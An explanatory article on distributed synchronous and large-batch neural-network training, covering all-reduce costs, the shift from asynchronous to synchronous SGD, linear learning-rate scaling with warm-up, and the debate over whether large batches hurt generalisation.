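# Large-batch and distributed synchronous training of neural networks, and what it means for the pace of AI progress

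## How one model is trained on many chips

Distributed synchronous training is the usual way to train a large neural network on many computer chips. Each chip processes a different share of the data, and the chips combine their results before each update to the model. Large-batch training uses more data for each update, so more chips can share the work.

The largest models have to be trained on many chips. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that training Llama 3 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A single TPU v5p, the Google chip in the chapter's worked example, would take nearly 900 years to do that many at half its peak speed, while about 19,000 of them would take 17 days.

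### What a training step does

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion of them. For each training example, the network makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text, and a loss function turns the prediction's error into a single number, the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small.

The gradient guides the search. It is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry therefore lowers the loss. The computer finds the gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the example through the network's layers to compute the loss, and the backward pass works from the loss back to the first layer.

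Averaging the gradient over the whole training set before every move would waste most of the work. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a survey by Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, gives the case of a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. The full gradient then costs ten times as much and points in exactly the same direction. Practitioners instead draw a random sample, the batch, and update the parameters from that. One such update is a step. The simplest rule for making it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

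θ_new = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ stands for all the parameters, B is the number of examples in the batch, and g₁ to g_B are the gradients from the single examples. The learning rate, η, sets how far the step moves the parameters, and it has to lie in a fairly narrow band. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, shows that at a low rate the loss hardly falls, while just above the best rate the numbers overflow and the run fails. Foreman advises finding the band with a trial of a few hundred steps before committing a whole machine.

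The batch gradient is an estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over all the data. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) quantifies its accuracy. The estimate is right on average, and its variance equals the variance of a single example's gradient divided by B. The typical error therefore shrinks with the square root of B, so a batch 100 times as large gives an estimate 10 times as accurate. This assumes independent draws. If the sampler never repeats an example from a dataset of D examples, the variance follows 1/B − 1/D instead, which makes little difference while B is far below D. A more accurate gradient allows a longer step, so one step on a large batch may be able to replace several steps on small ones.

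SGD is one optimiser, a rule for turning a gradient into an update. Language models mostly use Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or a descendant of it. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of the gradient's square (v). At each step, under the default settings, 90 percent of the old m and 99.9 percent of the old v carry over, and the new gradient and its square supply the rest. The parameter then moves by about η × m/√v. If its recent gradients are similar, the ratio is close to 1 in size and the parameter moves by roughly η. If they keep changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant doesn't change the update, because the constant cancels in the ratio. Adam has to store two extra numbers per parameter. In August 2026 Foreman still used AdamW, a variant that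 also pulls the parameters slightly towards zero, as the baseline for judging newer optimisers.

### Splitting a step among chips

Steps form a chain. Step 1,001 starts from the parameters that step 1,000 left behind, and no amount of hardware lets anyone compute it early. Inside a single step things are different, since the gradient of one example does not depend on the gradient of any other. Data parallelism makes use of this. In its synchronous form, a step runs as follows:

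1. Every chip starts with a full copy of the model, and all the copies have the same parameters.
2. The software cuts the batch into equal shares, one for each chip.
3. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its own share and averages the gradients it finds.
4. The chips exchange these local gradients in an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every chip holding the sum of them all. Dividing the sum by the number of chips gives the gradient of the whole batch.
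5. Each chip applies the same optimiser update to its own copy. The copies are identical again, and the next step can begin.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if a single chip had processed the entire batch. What the model learns therefore depends on the batch size, not on the number of chips.

The batch size also limits how many chips the batch can be split across. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gives the example of a batch of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) divided into 1,024 sequences. If each GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, has memory for two sequences at a time, 128 GPUs need four rounds of forward and backward passes per step, while 512 GPUs need one. With 1,024 GPUs, each would process a single sequence. Any additional GPUs would have no whole sequence to process unless the batch grew.

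Memory sets another limit, because every chip must hold the entire model. *How To Scale Your Model* counts 10 bytes per parameter when training with the Adam optimizer, so a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of at most about 9 billion parameters, not counting the memory needed for data. Larger models have to be divided among chips, and engineers worked out how to do that mainly between 2018 and 2024.

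### What the exchange costs

The gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the all-reduce moves a lot of data. In the most obvious arrangement, every chip sends its gradient to a central server and gets the combined result back. *GADGET* (2022), a paper on scheduling such jobs, puts the traffic at 2 × N × P numbers per step for N chips and P parameters. All of this traffic passes through the server, and it doubles when the number of chips doubles.

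A ring avoids the pile-up. Each chip cuts its gradient into N pieces and talks only to its neighbours. In the first phase every chip passes one piece to the next chip, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the result on. After N − 1 rounds each chip holds the finished sum of one piece. In the second phase the finished pieces travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them. A chip has then received 2(N − 1) pieces of P/N numbers each, or

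2 × P × (N − 1)/N

numbers in all. That is 1.5 numbers per parameter with 4 chips, 1.98 with 100 and 1.9998 with 10,000. However large the cluster, the figure never reaches two.

No scheme in which chips pass partial sums to one another can do better, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, prove in a few lines. Take one entry of the gradient. Before any chip can hold the full sum over N chips, at least N − 1 messages must have arrived somewhere. The other N − 1 chips still lack the full sum, and each needs at least one more message. That makes 2(N − 1) messages among N chips, which is the ring's figure exactly. (Network switches that do some of the adding themselves can roughly halve what the chips have to handle.)

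For a model of 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each chip receives about 28 gigabytes at every step. This takes about 0.16 seconds over one ring of TPU v5p chips, whose links carry 180 gigabytes a second counting both directions. The chips can keep computing during the exchange, because the backward pass finishes the last layer's gradient first. They can start exchanging that gradient while they compute the gradients of earlier layers.

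The exchange can overlap completely with the arithmetic only if each chip has enough arithmetic to do. The exchange takes the same time whether a chip has processed ten tokens or ten thousand, but the backward pass takes longer the more tokens the chip has. How To Scale Your Model sets the two times equal to find the minimum number of tokens per chip. The number of parameters cancels out, and the minimum is the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its link speed. For the TPU v5p, this is about 2,550 tokens if the exchange uses one ring, or 850 if it uses the links in all three directions of the chip's network. At 850 tokens per chip, a full pod of 8,960 chips needs a batch of at least 7.6 million tokens. The chapter concludes that communication rarely limits pure data parallelism, which is reasonable as long as the batch can be that large.

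Part of the communication time does grow with the cluster. Each message has a small fixed delay, whatever its size, and a ring all-reduce takes 2(N − 1) rounds of messages. *MG-WFBP* (2018), a paper on scheduling these exchanges, models the total time as a delay term proportional to N − 1 plus a data term that barely changes with N. *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, another chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, gives a delay of one microsecond per hop for Google's chips. At that rate, a single ring of 10,000 chips would lose 20 milliseconds per all-reduce. Software that runs a separate all-reduce for each layer incurs this delay every time, so engineers bundle layers together. Even so, Hugging Face warns that from about 512 GPUs, depending on the network, the delay starts to last longer than the computation it is meant to overlap with.

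### Compute and time

Two formulas recur throughout the subject. The first gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or about 4, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient for the parameters and one to compute the gradient passed to the previous layer. The formula leaves out some smaller items, notably the part of the work that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B, it gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations stated above.

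Batch size does not appear in it separately. Grouping the same tokens into larger batches leaves the arithmetic unchanged, and changes only the second formula:

training time = number of steps × time per step

The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. Suppose a model is to learn from 15 trillion tokens and a step takes 5 seconds:

| Batch size | Steps | Training time | Chips |
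|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million tokens | 30 million | 4.8 years | N |
| 16 million tokens | 0.94 million | 54 days | 32 × N |

The comparison depends on the assumption in the last column. A batch 32 times as large needs 32 times as many chips to keep each chip's load, and therefore the time per step, the same. On the original chips, each step would take 32 times as long, and the larger batch would save no time. Two further assumptions are that the exchange among all those chips is no slower and that the model learns as much from 15 trillion tokens in large batches as in small ones.

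Both batch sizes are realistic. Kaplan and colleagues used about 0.5 million tokens per batch for most of their runs, with a standard length of 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. According to Hugging Face, Meta's first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 14 trillion in batches of about 60 million. Those figures imply roughly 350,000 and 230,000 steps. A run that Foreman describes covered 7.77 trillion tokens in 154,391 steps, or about 50 million tokens a step. These are a handful of runs, not a survey, but between the smallest and the largest the data grew about a hundredfold while the number of steps hardly changed, so practically all the growth went into the batch size.

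Adding chips keeps speeding up training only while the two requirements of data parallelism named by McCandlish and colleagues hold: large batches must speed up learning, and the chips must communicate fast. Once the gradient estimate is already accurate, averaging over more examples adds computation but barely speeds up learning. A 2018 formula predicts the critical batch size, where these gains fade. Communication speed then limits how many chips can share a batch of that size before they spend their time waiting for one another. Work on large-scale training since 2012 has largely concerned these two limits.

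## 2012 to 2017: from asynchronous updates to ImageNet in one hour

In the early 2010s Google trained its largest neural networks on thousands of ordinary computers that did not wait for one another. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described the software, DistBelief, which ran on general-purpose processors (CPUs). The GPUs of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and sped up training only a little when a model did not fit in it.

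### DistBelief and the parameter server

DistBelief ran many copies of a model at once, each on its own part of the data. These replicas shared one set of parameters through a parameter server, a central store that holds the current parameters and applies every update to them. The store was split across many machines. With ten machines, for example, each would store and update a tenth of the parameters.

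In Dean and colleagues' Downpour SGD, each replica fetches the latest parameters, computes a gradient on one batch of data and sends the gradient to the server, which applies it as soon as it arrives. The training is asynchronous because each replica then repeats these steps without waiting for the others.

Waiting for every machine at each step looked too slow at this scale. A synchronous step lasts as long as its slowest machine, and one failed machine holds up the entire run. If each machine has a 1 percent chance of being slow in any given step, about one step in ten is slow with 10 machines, 63 percent are slow with 100, and practically all are slow with 1,000. With Downpour's asynchronous updates, the other replicas keep training when one fails or slows down.

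Dean and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that chose among 21,000 categories and was right more than 15 percent of the time, a relative improvement of over 60 percent on the best earlier result they knew of. They also trained a speech recogniser with 42 million parameters. They reported that the fastest method they tried on it, Downpour SGD with 200 replicas, reached the same accuracy as a GPU in less than a tenth of the time. But *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cites later work in which Downpour SGD on 1,600 processor cores was not significantly better than a single GPU for a network with all-to-all connections between layers.

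Dean and colleagues conceded that there was "little theoretical grounding for the safety of these operations". They kept training stable by using Adagrad, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own learning rate and lowers it as that parameter's squared gradients add up. They also started with a single replica before adding the rest. In the speech experiments, that replica trained alone for about ten hours.

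### What stale gradients do

The danger is that a gradient may be out of date when it arrives. While one replica computes, the others keep changing the parameters. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning*, a survey, write the asynchronous update as the ordinary one with a delay. For a single arriving gradient, it comes to

θ_new = θ_now − η × g(θ_old)

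where θ_old is the copy that the worker fetched earlier. The gradient's staleness is the number of updates the server has made since then.

Asynchronous updates can harm training even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, so that the gradient is θ and the best value is 0. Training starts at θ = 8 with a learning rate of 0.5. A single worker halves θ at every update, giving 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5. If four workers instead fetch the value 8 at the same moment, each computes a gradient of 8 and the server subtracts 4 for each of them, so θ goes 8, 4, 0, −4, −8. The second update reaches the best value, but the next two move θ as far from it as it was at the start. If the workers keep taking turns, the swings grow, first to −10, then to 12, then to about −14.

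A lower learning rate stops the swings but slows training. At a rate of 0.1, eight updates from the four workers bring θ to 2.4, whereas a single worker at 0.5 would have reached 0.03 after eight updates. Four synchronous workers at 0.5 would average their gradients and update θ once, from 8 to 4, with no risk of overshooting.

Real systems had far more staleness than this. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) measured it in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, using an asynchronous run in which 40 workers trained an 18-layer version of Inception, Google's image classifier. In the bottom layer, the average gradient was 39 updates old on arrival, as expected if each of the other 39 workers had made one update in the meantime. In the top layer, it was 14.5 updates old. The bottom layer's gradients were older because a worker reads that layer's parameters first, at the start of the forward pass,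 and finishes that layer's gradient last, at the end of the backward pass. For the same reason, staleness is worse in deeper networks.

To isolate the effect of staleness on accuracy, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using old gradients. The best error rate was 0.36 percent with fresh gradients, 0.47 percent at an average staleness of 20 updates and 0.79 percent at 50. These figures probably understate the harm from staleness, because above about 15 updates the team had to introduce the delay gradually to keep training stable. From 20 on they also lowered the initial learning rate, and some runs still failed and had to be restarted from new random parameters.

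### Backup workers

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore went back to synchronous training and first measured how much time was lost waiting for slow machines. They ran Inception on 100 workers with one GPU each and recorded when each gradient reached the parameter servers. The last few machines caused nearly all the delay. In 80 percent of the steps, 98 of the 100 gradients arrived within two seconds, but all 100 arrived that quickly in only 30 percent, and the longest wait was 310 seconds.

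So they stopped waiting for those. The method uses N + b workers, of which b are spare:

1. All N + b workers fetch the same parameters, those of step t.
2. Each worker computes a gradient on its own random examples and sends it to the server, labelled with the number t.
3. Once the server has N gradients labelled t, it averages them and updates the parameters.
4. The server discards the other b gradients when they arrive, and the slow workers go on to the newest parameters.

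No update to the model uses a stale gradient. DistBelief had already used a similar idea in a second training method, which worked on very large batches. A coordinator gave the last unfinished pieces of a batch to several replicas and used whichever result came first.

Discarding gradients shrinks the batch, so training needs more steps. When Chen and colleagues halved the number of gradients per step from 100 to 50, the steps needed rose from 76,200 to 137,500. They multiplied steps by the average waiting time for each possible split of 100 machines, and estimated that 96 workers and 4 spares would finish soonest.

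In the main experiment, on Inception, synchronous training with spares ended about half a percentage point more accurate than asynchronous training on the same number of machines. It took 3 hours longer with 53 workers, but finished 6 hours sooner with 106 and 18 hours sooner with 212. Its speed advantage grew with the number of machines, although asynchronous training was supposed to be the better choice at scale. On PixelCNN, a network that generates images, asynchronous training with 8 workers did worse than a single worker, and with 16 it did worse still. In under 13 hours, synchronous training reached a quality that took the single worker 40 hours and that the asynchronous runs never reached.

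Chen and colleagues also warned against judging such comparisons early in training. A synchronous run with a low learning rate reached 75 percent accuracy 1.5 times as fast as one with four times the learning rate, but its final accuracy was lower, at 77.3 percent compared with 78.2 percent.

The gain from the spare machines alone was smaller. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) tested them in Google's successor to DistBelief, again on Inception, with 50 workers. Four spares gave the shortest steps, at 1.93 seconds, and throughput rose by up to 15 percent. A fifth made the steps slightly longer because it added traffic at the parameter servers. After discounting for the extra machines, three spares were best, with a gain of 9.5 percent. Abadi and colleagues had designed TensorFlow for asynchronous training, but they now wrote that synchronous results contradicted the "commonly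 held belief" that large-scale learning requires asynchrony. They suggested this was because GPUs let hundreds of machines do work that had previously taken thousands, so there were fewer machines to wait for.

### ImageNet in one hour

A year later, researchers at Facebook took synchronous training much further. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers and about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Training usually ran for 90 epochs, or passes through the whole set. This took 29 hours with a batch of 256 images on 8 GPUs.

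In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues used 256 GPUs and a batch of 8,192, so each GPU still processed 32 images per step. Training took one hour and about 14,000 steps, down from 450,000 steps with the small batch. The network was practically as accurate. Its top prediction was wrong for 23.74 percent of the 50,000 validation images, compared with 23.60 percent with the small batch. Both figures are averages over five runs, which typically differed by about 0.1 percentage points.

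The 32 GPU servers were connected by ordinary 50-gigabit Ethernet. ResNet-50's gradient takes up 100 megabytes, and an all-reduce moves about twice that. To finish within the 120 milliseconds of the backward pass, the exchange needs about 15 gigabits per second. A ring all-reduce among the servers would have needed 62 rounds of messages. Goyal and colleagues instead had servers exchange data in pairs, with the distance between partners doubling each round, which took 10 rounds and ran three times as fast. As they went from 8 GPUs to 352 and increased the batch in proportion, the time per step rose by only 12 percent.

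The harder problem was to learn as much from 14,000 steps as from 450,000. The solution was the linear scaling rule: when the batch becomes k times as large, multiply the learning rate by k. Goyal and colleagues justify it by comparing k small steps with one large step over the same images. Write g_j(θ) for the average gradient on the j-th small batch at parameters θ. After k small steps from θ₀, the parameters are

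θ_k = θ₀ − η × [g₁(θ₀) + g₂(θ₁) + … + g_k(θ_k₋₁)]

One step on all k batches together, with a learning rate η′, leads to

θ′ = θ₀ − η′ × [g₁(θ₀) + g₂(θ₀) + … + g_k(θ₀)] / k

The brackets differ only in the parameters used to compute the gradients. The first uses slightly newer parameters for each successive gradient, while the second uses θ₀ for all of them. If the gradients hardly change over k small steps, the brackets are nearly equal, and the two routes end at nearly the same parameters when η′/k = η, or η′ = kη.

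Other rules did much worse at a batch of 8,192. With the learning rate kept at 0.1, the network took 32 times fewer steps of the same length, and its error was 41.67 percent. Multiplying the rate by the square root of 32, because the noise in the gradient shrinks by that factor, gave an error of 26.22 percent. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the linear rule predates their paper. Alex Krizhevsky had used it by 2014, but saw the error rise by a percentage point when the batch grew from 128 to 1,024. Chen and colleagues had also found, as a rule of thumb, that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the number of workers.

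### Why training needs a warm-up

The assumption that gradients hardly change over k steps fails at the start of training, when the network is changing rapidly. In a one-parameter model with loss aθ²/2, the gradient is aθ, so a larger a means the gradient changes faster as θ moves. Suppose θ starts at 1 and training uses Facebook's numbers, a small-batch rate of 0.1 and k = 32. If a is 0.1, the 32 small steps lead to 0.72 and the single large step, with a rate of 3.2, leads to 0.68, which is close. If a is 1, the small steps lead to 0.03, almost at the minimum, but the large step leads to −2.2, which is further from the minimum than the starting point.

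Warm-up avoids such leaps by starting with a low learning rate. Goyal and colleagues tried two forms of it at a batch size of 8,192. In the first, they held the rate at 0.1 for five epochs and then switched to 3.2. The training error jumped at the switch and never fully recovered, and the final validation error was 25.88 percent, worse than the 24.84 percent without warm-up. In the second, they raised the rate from 0.1 to 3.2 over five epochs, or about 780 steps, by an equal amount at every step. This gave the validation error of 23.74 percent. By the time the rate was high, the network had left the phase in which its gradients changed quickly, and the scaling rule's assumption was roughly true.

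The training error supports this explanation. After about 20 epochs, the curves for batches of 256 and 8,192 nearly coincided, as they should if one large step is equivalent to 32 small ones. Goyal and colleagues concluded that large batches made the network harder to train but no worse on new images, which other researchers disputed. The result depended on initialisation as well as warm-up. Each block of layers was set to pass its input on unchanged at first, and without this the error at 8,192 was 24.11 percent.

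The rule held over a wide range and then broke down:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 1,024 | 0.4 | 23.53% |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 23.56% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | 24.79% |
| 32,768 | 12.8 | 27.6% |
| 65,536 | 25.6 | 34.0% |

The last two errors follow from the accuracies that You and colleagues list for Facebook's method. Beyond 65,536, training failed altogether.

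The limit on batch size depended more on the model than on the amount of data. When Goyal and colleagues repeated the test on a version of ImageNet with 6.8 million images, about five times as many as before, the error again began to rise above a batch of 8,192. But when Yang You and colleagues applied the scaling rule and warm-up to AlexNet, an older image classifier, they could not go above a batch of 1,024 without losing accuracy. With a batch of 4,096, AlexNet did no better than chance at the learning rate the rule prescribes, and the best rate they found gave 53.1 percent accuracy, compared with 58.3 percent for a batch of 512.

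### From one hour to seconds

Other groups soon beat the one-hour record on the same task:

| Source | Batch size | Hardware | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 8,192 | 256 GPUs | 60 minutes | 76.3% |
| You and colleagues | 32,768 | 2,048 Intel processors | 20 minutes | 75.4% |
| Akiba and colleagues | 32,768 | 1,024 GPUs | 15 minutes | 74.9% |
| Yamazaki and colleagues | 81,920 | 2,048 GPUs | 75 seconds | 75.1% |

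In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017) again found that the main difficulty lay at the start of training. They began with RMSprop, an optimiser that, like Adam, divides each gradient by its recent size, and switched to SGD gradually because a sudden change damaged the result. Yang You and colleagues used LARS, an optimiser that adjusts the learning rate of each layer separately. The accuracies in the table are not strictly comparable, because You's team altered their training images less than Facebook did, which lowered their accuracy at every batch size. You's team also point out that Akiba and colleagues report no small-batch result, so we can't tell how much the larger batch reduced their accuracy.

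*Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (Yamazaki, Kasagi et al., 2019) used batches of 81,920 images, which left only 16 steps per epoch and 1,440 in the entire run. With larger batches, accuracy fell below 74.9 percent, the target set by MLPerf, an industry contest that measures how fast a system can train a model to a fixed quality.

The ResNet-50 record kept falling, and in 2023 NVIDIA reported a time of 11 seconds. The contest has since moved on to larger models. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports training DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, to the contest's target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. Reaching the target takes far less training than a full run. The same task took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, so four times the hardware made training 2.7 times as fast, though CoreWeave describes the scaling as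 near-linear.

### Why more chips came to mean larger batches

By late 2017, as You and colleagues observed, most successful attempts to speed up ImageNet training were synchronous, partly because synchronous training was more accurate. Errors were also much easier to find, because a synchronous run behaves like a run on a single machine. Synchronous training could also do without the parameter server, where traffic from all the workers piles up. As Tang and colleagues note, researchers came to prefer all-reduce for that reason, and all-reduce does not suit workers that run asynchronously. Synchronous methods mostly replaced asynchronous ones until new asynchronous methods appeared in the 2020s.

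In asynchronous training, an extra machine adds more updates per hour without changing the batch size for each update. In synchronous training, all the machines work together on each update, so an extra machine helps only if the batch is large enough to give it a worthwhile share.

Using more chips now meant training with larger batches, which soon became difficult for many models. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019) reports that SSD, a network that locates objects in pictures, needed 22 percent more epochs when the batch grew from 256 to 1,024, and a further 27 percent at 2,048. A year later Google was using a machine with 4,096 chips. In *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020), Kumar, Wang and colleagues got around the fixed batch size by dividing the models themselves among the chips, and trained four of the contest's models in 16 to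 28 seconds each.

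## 2016 to 2021: whether large batches harm the model or need special optimisers

Using more chips meant using larger batches, so researchers needed to know whether larger batches had side effects. Some argued that a network trained on large batches does worse on new data however long it trains. Others blamed the training setup, and a third group designed new optimisers for large batches.

### Sharp minima

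Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, made the best-known case that large batches harm the model. The networks they trained with large batches fitted the training data about as well as those trained with small batches, but were less accurate on new data. This difference is known as the generalisation gap.

They blamed the shape of the loss around the final parameters. Training ends near a minimum, a point where any small change to the parameters raises the loss. The loss rises steeply around a sharp minimum and slowly around a flat one. The loss on new data differs slightly from the loss on training data, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and its training loss is aθ²/2, which has its minimum at 0. On new data, the loss follows the same curve but has its minimum at 0.1. If training stops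 at θ = 0, the loss on new data is 0.005a, which is 0.005 for a flat minimum with a = 1 and 0.5 for a sharp one with a = 100.

For a real network, Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the final parameters x for the highest training loss f:

sharpness = 100 × (highest f in the box − f(x)) / (1 + f(x))

The box lets each parameter x_i change by up to ε × (|x_i| + 1), where ε is 0.001 or 0.0005. Finding the true maximum within the box would take too much computation, so the paper uses ten rounds of a standard search, and its figures are therefore lower bounds.

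They trained six small networks with Adam, using batches of 256 examples and batches of a tenth of the training data. Each run continued until the training loss stopped improving. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of 50,000 small training photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The table gives averages over five runs, with ε at 0.001:

| Network and data | Large batch | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
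|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 6,000 | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 72,000 | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 80.0% / 77.3% | 29 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 49.6% / 46.5% | 30 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 13 / 422 |

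Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the parameters out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones. To test this, they trained networks with small batches, saved a copy after every epoch, and continued training each copy with large batches. The runs that started from the earliest copies still ended in sharp minima. Those that started from later copies reached flatter minima and better accuracy, which suggests that small-batch training had already brought the parameters close to a flat minimum.

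One of their other experiments fits the theory less well. When they randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, the large-batch versions of the two deep networks became more accurate than the small-batch ones (90.3 percent against 89.8, and 65.9 against 63.1). The large-batch versions of the shallow networks stayed 1 to 1.5 points behind. All four large-batch networks still ended up in sharp minima, with sharpness values between 104 and 469, so sharpness did no visible harm in at least the deep networks.

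### Too few steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, replied that the gap came from taking too few steps. If every batch size gets the same number of epochs, a batch of 4,096 gets one step for every 32 steps of a batch of 128. Keskar's team had not limited the number of epochs and had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that this was a poor reason to stop. When they kept the learning rate high for longer, the validation error barely changed, but the network was more accurate after they lowered the rate.

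They also measured how far the parameters travelled from their starting point. At every batch size, the distance grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, so if 1,000 steps cover a certain distance, covering twice that distance takes about a million steps. They argued informally that flat minima lie far from the starting point, so a run with few steps cannot reach them. This argument keeps Keskar's link between flatness and accuracy but gives a different reason why large batches miss the flat minima.

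Hoffer and colleagues then changed large-batch training in three ways:

1. They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. The random part of an SGD step has a variance proportional to η²/B, so this keeps it constant.
2. They changed batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts the batch's average from each intermediate value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. They computed these statistics over groups of 128 examples, whatever the batch size, and called the method ghost batch normalisation.
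3. They trained for as many steps as the small-batch run, which for most of the networks meant 32 times as many epochs.

A 44-layer ResNet reached 92.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 128, but only 86.1 percent with 4,096. The new learning rate raised the large-batch result to 89.3 percent, adding ghost batch normalisation raised it to 90.5, and adding the extra steps raised it to 93.1. With all three changes, large-batch training beat the small-batch result on five of the six smaller image tasks tested and came within 0.2 points of it on the sixth.

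This is good evidence that large batches need not harm a network, but not that they save time, because the full recipe takes as many steps as before and 32 times as much computation. Without the extra steps, the ResNet was still 2.3 points short. Facebook's one-hour ImageNet run, which used the linear scaling rule, soon showed that the number of steps could also be reduced on a larger task.

### Three regimes

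In the most thorough study, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google (2019) trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a data set and an optimiser. The data sets ranged from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences. The optimisers were plain SGD and two forms of SGD with momentum, in which each step uses a running sum of recent gradients instead of only the latest one.

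For each workload and batch size, they counted the steps needed to reach a fixed validation error. They retuned the learning rate, momentum and any learning-rate schedule at every batch size, usually trying 100 combinations, and kept the run that reached the target in the fewest steps.

The results followed the same pattern on every workload. At small batch sizes, doubling the batch halved the number of steps. Shallue and colleagues call this perfect scaling, because the total amount of data stays the same and all the extra parallelism goes towards faster training. At larger batch sizes, returns diminished. Doubling the batch still cut the number of steps, but by less than half, so training used more data in total. Beyond a maximum useful batch size, the number of steps stopped falling.

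The batch sizes at which these changes occurred depended heavily on the workload. Perfect scaling ended at a batch of 16 in one case and 8,192 in another, and the maximum useful batch ranged from about 512 to about 65,000. Part of the difference was due to the model. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than the older VGG-11. On a set of news sentences, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, could use larger batches than the older LSTM.

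The optimiser also affected the limits. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 with plain SGD and 256 with momentum, although momentum saved no steps at small batch sizes. The data set had less influence, and larger sets did not consistently allow larger batches. Shallue and colleagues found no simple property that would predict the limits, so anyone with a new workload had to find them by trial and error, which took a lot of compute.

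They also checked whether larger batches harmed the finished model and found "no evidence that larger batch sizes degrade out-of-sample performance". A larger batch never increased the number of steps needed to reach the goal. On two small image sets, they trained until more training hardly helped, and all batch sizes ended with almost the same error. Reaching that point took millions of steps for small batches and thousands of epochs for large ones, far more training than practitioners would normally do.

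Large batches sometimes needed extra regularisation, meaning measures that stop a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training set. With batches above 16,384, ResNet-50 reached a 25 percent error within the training budget only after Shallue and colleagues added label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the right answer. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and made no apparent difference at small ones. So the noise of small batches probably helps a network on new data, as Keskar's team believed, but label smoothing can substitute for it and takes little extra computation.

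### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Shallue and colleagues traced much of the dispute to tuning. If researchers tune the learning rate for one batch size and use a fixed rule to set it for the others, the comparison favours the first batch size. Keskar's team had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes they compared. They had presumably also computed batch normalisation over the full batch, which Hoffer's team found to lower accuracy. In Shallue's experiments, the best learning rate tended to rise with the batch size, but it did not always follow a linear or square-root rule, and sometimes it fell.

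The other cause was the training budget. If both batch sizes train for the same number of epochs, the small batch takes more steps, so the large batch can keep up only while scaling is perfect. If both train for the same number of steps, as in Hoffer's full recipe, the large batch processes more data. The choice of budget can therefore make either batch size look better. In 2018 Masters and Luschi reported that the small CIFAR-10 ResNet became less accurate at batch sizes above 16. They used plain SGD and trained for the same number of epochs at every batch size, and Shallue and colleagues found that perfect scaling ends at 16 for that network and optimiser.

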